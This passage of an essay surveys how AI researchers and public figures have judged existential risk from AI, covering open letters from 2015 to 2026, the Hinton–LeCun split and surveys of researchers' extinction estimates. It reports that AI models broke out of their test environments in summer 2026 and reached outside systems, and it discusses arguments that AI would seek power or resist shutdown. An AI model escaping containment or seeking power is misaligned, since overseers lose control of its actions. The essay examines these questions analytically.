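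An open letter from January 2015 shows how hard it was to tell the camps apart. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, published it and listed Tegmark as the contact. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that the first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. The list later grew to more than 8,000 names. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* records that Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed, as did Oren Etzioni, who would soon accuse Bostrom of alarmism.

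So many people could sign the letter because it committed them to very little. The signatories recommended more research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. Journalists nevertheless presented the letter as a plea to save humanity from machines, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*. One signatory, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, told the magazine that the purpose was to calm the hysteria. The magazine granted that some AI researchers were extremely concerned about superintelligence, but called them an "extreme minority".

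### Scott Alexander's list of researchers

In May 2015, Scott Alexander published *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list of researchers who took the danger seriously, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He thought journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, such as LeCun and Andrew Ng of the search company Baidu, and never asked whether other researchers disagreed. He recalled that when he first took an interest in the subject, around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone but "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Hawking, Gates and Musk spoke up, people told him to come back when real experts believed in it.

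Alexander set three conditions for his list:

- The person had to be among the most prestigious researchers, either a full professor with many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist at a big company.
- The person had to work in AI and machine learning.
- The person had to have made several strong statements supporting "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI".

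A singularity is the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer follow. Ten of the twelve people on the list were contemporary researchers, including Russell, Shane Legg (a co-founder of DeepMind) and Richard Sutton (co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning). The other two, Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, were no longer alive.

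The "and/or" in the third condition means the list includes people who expected superintelligence soon but did not fear it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, thought machines would surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's evolutionary heirs. Others were alarmed. David McAllester, a machine learning professor in Chicago, called the singularity an "incredibly dangerous scenario", and Sutton predicted that "superintelligent slaves" would become superintelligent adversaries.

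The list disproves the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried. It can't show how common the worry was, because Alexander looked only for people who shared it. Popular Science's description, "extreme minority", could therefore have been correct even if every name on the list belonged there. Hinton and Bengio were not on the list.

Alexander thought believers and sceptics in the field both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic. He agreed with the sceptics that human-level AI was nowhere near and that anyone demanding a ban on AI research was "an idiot". Krakovna (2015) passed on this reassuring conclusion in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, published on the Future of Life Institute's website. The agreement depended on superintelligence being far away and did not last.

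### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell, 2016

A year later Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter by asking fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None of them chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5% of the respondents, or 74 people, agreed with him. He published the results in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

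The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts when they expected superintelligent AI, not whether they considered it a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", yet he was worried. They also noted that the same answers would support the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", since 75% had given some date.

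Bostrom, by contrast, had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. His survey is better evidence than Etzioni's of what researchers feared. But a world with more unemployment and surveillance might be "on balance bad" without humanity going extinct, so the figure does not show that half of them expected an existential risk.

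The quarrel about questionnaires reflected a disagreement about whether a distant danger deserves attention now. Etzioni saw the distance as a reason not to worry. Dafoe and Russell replied that by this logic we should ignore climate change too, and they doubted that experts can tell how far off the danger is. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that a leading expert's confident denial can be very weak evidence, though not that experts are usually wrong in this way.

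In a short published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He conceded little on the substance and said that time would tell.

### The statements of 2023

Four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, signed by more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders. It asked AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, as Goudarzi (2023) recounts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Musk signed, as did Bengio, who had complained of fear-mongering eight years before, but executives of the major AI companies did not.

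The pause letter's first citation on the risks of AI was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised large language models. The four had not meant it to support a warning about superhuman minds, and they published a reply within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but objected that it was full of hype and drew attention to imaginary dangers while companies were already exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they build their systems and to hold them responsible for the results. They too were experts warning the public about AI, so people who understood the technology disagreed about the letter.

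Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He left Google that spring, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of systems like those he had helped design. The first worry he raised in the newspapers was misuse. He told the New York Times that it was hard to see how anyone could keep "bad actors" from using the technology for bad things.

On 30 May Hinton signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. The signatories declared that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The organisers kept the text short on purpose. According to the center's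 *Statement on AI Risk*, they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, so that worried experts would learn about one another.

The organisers relied openly on professional standing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists textbook authors, three Turing Award winners and the two most cited computer scientists, Hinton and Bengio, among the signatories. One of the three Turing laureates, Martin Hellman, won for cryptography. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, as did a former president of Estonia. The list reads like an answer to the critics of 2015, who had wanted to hear from people who grapple with making AI work. The statement is a single sentence that names no cause, date or remedy, so it does not show whether the signatories all feared the same thing.

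### The split among the deep learning pioneers

Neither LeCun nor any leader of Meta, where he worked, signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that two of the three "Godfathers of AI" were at the top of the list and the third was missing.

Bojić (2025), in *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI*, compared long public interviews with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. He took two with each man, one recent and one at least a year older, and sorted passages using 48 codes grouped into seven themes. Hinton's interviews contained 28 passages on superintelligence, extinction and other long-term dangers, and Hinton repeatedly put the probability of human extinction at 10 to 20%. Bengio spoke of extinction or of the replacement of the human species ten times. LeCun's interviews contained five passages on long-term dangers, and he did not endorse the risk of extinction in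 any of them.

The contrast would probably have been greater if Bojić had adjusted for length, because one of LeCun's interviews ran for more than two and a half hours. But Bojić coded everything alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have found 28 passages or 15. He also chose interviews that touched on the risks of AI, so the counts can't show how often the three men raise the subject unprompted. Nor do they measure how often the news quotes them.

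The three men's reasons are more informative than the counts. LeCun expects machines to become smarter than people, but he holds that they would want to dominate people only if they had "hard-wired drives" to do so, which engineers can leave out. The argument from instrumental convergence, by contrast, is that a machine would seek power as a means to almost any goal, even if nobody built in a desire for it. All three men know how to train a neural network, but LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio, in large part over whether intelligent machines would come to seek power without anyone intending it.

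Hinton and Bengio want strong international rules, and Bengio has called for binding treaties. LeCun instead worries that strict regulation would stifle open research and leave a few companies in control of what everyone reads. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger".

Of the three, Bengio has changed his position the most. In 2015 he spoke for researchers annoyed by alarmists. In 2024 he told an interviewer that superhuman AI might be 5 to 20 years away, and in 2025 he said 2 to 10. LeCun's position has hardly changed. Even in 2015 he was milder about the alarmists than others, and called Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". Bojić found LeCun's position stable between March and December 2024, though LeCun played down existential risk further in the later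 interview.

### A wider cast, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues to general readers that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and it demands an international halt. Both men had signed the mild letter of 2015. Yudkowsky had been making the argument long before Hawking took it up. His authority rests on the argument itself, since he has never trained a leading AI system or held a university chair.

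A month later the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the musician will.i.am, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama on national security. Prince Harry and will.i.am were not experts on neural networks, but they lent the statement their fame, much as Hawking had done in 2014. Together the names showed that the worry crossed party lines. Requiring public support also gave people outside science a reason to sign, because it meant the public should have a say.

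Organisations as well as individuals support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and campaigners such as Pause AI. Unlike a computer scientist, a teachers' union can claim to speak for its members. But those members may worry more about jobs and children than about extinction, so the union's support for human control is weak evidence of its views on existential risk.

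In the summer and autumn of 2026, many of the warnings came from inside AI companies. Employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed on its own to admit outside evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Later that month, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council.

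Other insiders were harsher. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence, as Chivers reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Insiders have an authority that Hawking lacked, because they may have seen systems that nobody outside the company has used, but the public usually can't check what they saw.

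Independent scientists and company scientists also began to issue joint warnings. Hinton and Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in a paper arguing that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they urged governments to act. Good had described the same process in 1965, and Hawking and his co-authors had cited him for it in 2014, but some of the people now presenting the idea worked in the laboratories where it might happen.

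In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee advanced AI. They had a more concrete reason than the 2023 signatories, because AI models had broken out of their test environments that summer and reached outside systems, including those of the company Hugging Face. The scientists wanted developers to cut models off from all outside networks during testing and let independent overseers watch the tests. They also wanted a register of serious incidents. LeCun did not sign this letter either. According to the Russian-language report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), he described the incidents as engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat. Both sides accept that the break-outs happened, but they disagree about whether better engineering will prevent them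 as systems become more capable.

Hinton has increasingly taken these warnings to politicians. He briefed members of Congress in September, and in November he warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He sometimes relays other people's warnings rather than drawing on his own research. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) reports that on 11 November he passed on the fears of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and said he would repeat them to a group of government leaders that Friday. Christiano had signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student.

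In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. He later called an AI takeover something like a coin toss if the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. The earlier estimate may not depend on those conditions, so the two figures don't necessarily mean that he had become more pessimistic. Hinton's own estimate of 10 to 20% is for extinction within thirty years. A politician who hears all of these figures from one Nobel laureate could easily mistake them for estimates of the same risk.

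Later in November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. He asked the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable. Meta's leaders had stayed off the list in 2023. On 30 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

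### Do company heads warn of danger to help their business?

Many people find it odd that executives call their own product a threat to humanity and keep building it. One explanation is that the warnings are advertising. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, argued in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for an executive like Altman. The warnings could help sales because customers who believe a program is powerful enough to end the world will probably also believe it can do routine work such as accounting.

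Some also suspect that companies want to shape the law. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) recalls that social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote it. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz wondered whether the extinction statement had the same purpose, and noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque. TVW reports that sceptics still fear rules that favour large companies over smaller competitors. If a safety licence cost ten million dollars, for instance, a large company could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to close.

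One way to test the charge is to look at what company heads have been willing to sign.

| Statement | What the signatories asked for | Heads of leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | DeepMind's founders signed |
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | None from the major companies |
| May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed |
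| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | None from the major companies |

They signed when signing required nothing of them and stayed away when it would have stopped their work. We would expect this from people who want a reputation for caution without giving anything up, but also from people who are sincerely afraid and think that a company that stops alone will lose its lead to a less careful rival. The proposals of autumn 2026 for joint limits would remove that excuse, because everyone would slow down together. But required safeguards would burden the companies with the least money most, so the proposals are compatible with either motive.

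The charge that such warnings are marketing explains much less about people outside the companies. Hawking, Bostrom and Russell had no chatbot to sell in 2014. Bengio complained in 2015 that talk of extreme danger might scare investors away, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such talk has always been good marketing. Even some founders held their views before they had a company to promote. Legg, who later helped to found DeepMind, wrote in his doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power". Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely. Coxon's warning came at a financial cost because, according to NDTV, he left Anthropic before his shares in the company had vested.

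Self-interest could also explain silence about the risk. LeCun's dissent in 2023 was not merely the view of his employer, Meta, although the company was giving its models away for anyone to use and had reason to fear strict rules. He has since left Meta and still says the same, but he now has an AI company of his own. Meta's current AI chief, meanwhile, warns of losing control of AI.

A chief executive's financial interest is a good reason not to count their signature as independent evidence of danger, but it has no bearing on whether an AI system would resist being switched off. Without the executives, the May 2023 list still includes Hinton, Bengio and Russell, and the argument that LeCun rejects is unchanged.

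## Do the best-known deep learning researchers speak for their field?

Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, while Yann LeCun considers it close to zero. Surveys suggest that many AI researchers agree with each of them. In the latest large survey, about half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something comparably bad. But when another team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% mentioned existential risk. Much of the difference between these results comes from the questions.

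### The chance of extinction

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which went to about 20,000 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The survey drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

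AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wording of the question on extinction, which had three versions, with each respondent getting one at random. In the general version, respondents gave the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The second version covered the same outcome, but only if it came from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The third added a time limit of 100 years, and the median was 5%.

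These medians are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause the disaster, so it can't be more likely than the disaster from any cause. No one gave contradictory answers, because different people answered each version, but randomly formed groups should hold much the same views. Perhaps mentioning a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. AI Impacts acknowledges that the answers depend on wording, which is why it asks several versions.

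Respondents also disagreed widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general version ran from 0 to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general version of the question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

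Researchers' mean estimate of the risk of extinction rose by only about two percentage points in a year, so the doubling of the median doesn't show that their fear doubled. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. If two in every hundred respondents to the fourth survey had written 5% instead of 10%, the median across the three versions would have fallen below 10% again.

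The figures also cover outcomes other than extinction. Someone who expects machines to push people out of every important decision, but leave them alive, could give a high answer. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but thinks the share may be low, based on respondents' written comments.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) suspected that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate. In the summer of 2024, they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). AI Impacts puts their response rate at 4%, but it gives this figure while defending its own survey against theirs.

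One of their questions was "What worries you most about AI?", and people replied in their own words. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading the 3,718 replies and sorting them by topic. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people. The share was about the same in universities and in industry.

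The 3.4% figure for existential risk is correct, but it leaves out some closely related worries. Another 4.0% of replies were about keeping AI under control and aligned with human values, 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% about AI being unsafe in some unspecified way (including "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety"), and 1.0% about people losing their agency. Together with existential risk, these topics add up to 12%. The share of replies that raised at least one of them may be somewhat lower, since the shares for all topics add up to about 137%, which means many replies fell under several. Grouping also supports the other side of the argument, because nearly a quarter of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

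No topic got a large share. A low share in an open question means that other things came to mind first. More than nine in ten researchers left out misinformation, for example, but this doesn't show that they don't care about it.

### How one researcher can produce both headlines

A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction and also be nearly certain that AI-generated disinformation will damage the next few elections in her country. She would answer 5% if AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, and disinformation if the UCL team asked what worries her most. Both answers would honestly reflect the same views.

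If 100 researchers all thought as she does, a newspaper could accurately report the first survey under the headline "AI researchers see a one in 20 chance of human extinction" and the second under "Not one AI researcher worries most about extinction".

There is evidence that many real researchers think like this. In its fourth survey, AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents chose substantial or extreme concern for AI making false information easier to spread, 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Misinformation came well ahead of loss of control, as it did at UCL. But 46% is more than ten times the share who raised control and alignment unprompted at UCL, because people can mark every item on a list as serious but usually name only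 one or two topics when asked an open question.

Someone might object that the imaginary researcher isn't consistent. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, far more than anyone expects from disinformation. Perhaps she doesn't really mean 5%, or perhaps she doesn't worry in proportion to expected deaths. Most people worry more about dangers that are close and that they can do something about.

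The second possibility is a serious problem for the AI Impacts figures. AI Impacts itself discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that a person with a tiny probability in mind would probably write 0% or 1%. It adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give answers similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. These are good reasons not to dismiss the 5%, but the experiment makes it hard to treat the number as a precise belief.

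Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to asking the question at all. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that its wording promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts points out that half of its respondents had to consider everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. That addresses the order of the questions, but Dietterich's objection to the question itself still applies, since a person who has never thought about extinction must put a number on it. The UCL question avoids this problem, but its answers don't show what the researchers who wrote about jobs or privacy think about extinction.

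### Where Hinton and LeCun fall

Hinton's 10 to 20% is not an extreme position among the people AI Impacts surveyed, about a quarter of whom gave 25% or more. The comparison makes him look slightly more moderate than he is, because his estimate covers only extinction within thirty years, while theirs also covers disempowerment and mostly has no time limit. LeCun's position isn't extreme either. In 2023 at least one respondent in 20 answered 0%, and even in the fourth survey nearly half gave less than 10%.

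The field is less united behind what Hinton and Bengio want done. AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace and a slower pace each got 34%, and the current pace got 29%. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% between the third and fourth surveys. By contrast, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. A politician who assumes Hinton and Bengio speak for AI researchers would be roughly right about the demand for safety research but would overestimate the demand for slowing down.

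### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated why estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, differ so much. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also emailed doctoral students, some of his own contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which he did the study.

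He asked how far they agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 77% agreed (his summary gives 78%). This is a mild statement, since respondents could agree with it whatever they thought the probability of a catastrophe was. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A researcher can consistently think that people exaggerate the risks and that the risks still deserve concern.

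Field also tested whether people knew terms that safety researchers use, such as instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine would seek resources and survival whatever its goal. He writes in his summary that only 21% had heard of it, but his detailed results show that more had. In those results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little. Many also accepted something close to the idea, with 51% agreeing that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

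People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlation was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The influence could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

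Another of Field's results doesn't support his explanation. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the warnings had about as little effect as the article. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, so he could have missed a moderate effect. But if respondents read the case against uncontrolled AI and remain unconvinced, they are not sceptical only because nobody has explained it to them.

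Respondents' answers to the statements tended to be correlated. Some saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own that people could always switch off, while others expected it to develop drives that nobody had intended. LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio over much the same question, so their dispute seems to reflect one in the wider field on this point.

### Who answers, and who gets asked

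About 85 to 90% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its last two surveys never replied. If those who replied were unusually worried, the results exaggerate the field's concern. A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from an audience at Harvard was about 50% before the event, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience came from a different population and answered a slightly different question more than two years later, so self-selection explains only part of the gap.

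AI Impacts took several precautions against self-selection. Its 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and it offered payment to attract people without a special interest. It also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so safety enthusiasts can't explain the overall median.

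The remaining selection bias could halve the survey's figure, but it is unlikely to mean that the view is rare. In the fourth survey, 51 of every 100 respondents gave at least 10%. Suppose researchers with such views were three times as likely to reply as the others, an effect that a commenter on an AI Impacts post considered implausibly large. With equal response rates, there would have been 17 of them for every 49 others, or about 26%. For the true share to be 10%, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply.

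The UCL survey is more prone to such errors if its response rate really was 4%. We don't know whether the researchers who didn't respond would have mentioned existential risk more often or less often than those who did.

Survey results also depend on who is invited. AI Impacts finds people through published papers, and the leading AI companies now publish less, so its sample probably includes too few of their researchers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former employees of these companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and safety staff are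 overrepresented, so the interviews include too many worried researchers. Neither the survey nor the interviews give a reliable picture of opinion inside the companies.

### Answers from before 2025

| Survey | Answers collected | Recipients | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, third survey | 2023 | About 20,000 published authors | 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
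| UCL | Summer 2024 | AI researchers in more than 90 countries | 4%, according to AI Impacts | What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| AI Impacts, fourth survey | December 2024 | 19,874 published authors | 10% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10% |
| Field | 2025 or earlier | 1,090 people, mostly published authors | About 10% | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |

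The large surveys don't measure how researchers reacted to the progress of 2025 and 2026. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that the UCL team collected its answers before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, arrived. These models were still new when AI Impacts ran its fourth survey. Both surveys also predate the break-outs of summer 2026.

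Newer results come from smaller groups or answer other questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if things continued as they were. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a $100 billion financial loss with no deaths. The five risks they rated most severe included false information and dangerous AI capabilities, one worry from each side of the public debate.

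The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development. Both figures are higher than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in a December 2024 poll. But even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the two polls used different questions. Opinion may have shifted after the summer's incidents, though these polls are weak evidence of that.

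Asking AI systems doesn't help much either, because their answers may repeat the surveys. In November 2026 Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and the median answer was 10%. Because 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities, Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written.

### What does building neural networks qualify someone to say?

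The people who build AI systems arguably have the best evidence about AI risk. They see what new models can do first, and they see training failures that are never published. Lawyers and economists have to rely on other people to judge whether a system might acquire a goal that nobody intended, because that is partly a technical question.

AI Impacts makes a more modest case for surveying researchers. People often claimed that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the surveys show that this is false even if every estimate in them is badly wrong. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and AI Impacts prefers the explicit guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

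But a forecast of catastrophe needs more than technical knowledge. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things:

- Engineers build a system capable of taking control. A researcher puts this at 80%.
- The system has a dangerous goal. She puts this at 30% if the first happens.
- Companies and governments fail to stop it in time. She puts this at 20% if the first two happen.

The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 5%. Her training bears mainly on the first two numbers and gives her no special authority on the third, which depends on what governments do. A political scientist who has studied how governments handle dangerous technologies might accept her first two numbers but put the third at 50%, which would raise the total to 12%.

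Researchers' forecasts about AI itself aren't very consistent either. In the fourth survey, respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts instead asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. The forecast for tasks had also moved from 2059 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was released between those two surveys and evidently surprised many researchers.

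Some therefore regard forecasting as a separate skill and turn to superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters' estimates of existential risk were about a tenth of the experts'. The two groups come much closer on smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

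Superforecasters earned their record on questions whose answers are now known, such as who won an election. It is unclear how well their skill applies to an event that has never happened and would leave nobody to score the forecasts. The builders' poor record is a reason to trust their percentages less, but it doesn't show that a superforecaster's percentage is right.

Both sides can question whether their opponents have the relevant expertise. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, argues against sceptics that being an expert in one branch of AI doesn't make someone an expert in AI safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. By the same reasoning, Hinton's work on neural networks doesn't make him an expert on how governments would respond to a dangerous machine. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading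 AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but acknowledged that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

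## Whom do ethicists cite when they write about AI risk?

When ethicists write about superintelligent AI, they mostly respond to Nick Bostrom and a few others who have argued about the subject at length. Some are philosophers and others are computer scientists, but few have trained a leading AI system. Ethicists rarely mention Geoffrey Hinton or Yann LeCun, whose disagreement is prominent in the public debate. The evidence for this is thin, consisting mainly of one reader's notes on the journals, a study of texts from 2019 and earlier, and a count of references in an encyclopedia.

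### One reader's tour of the journals

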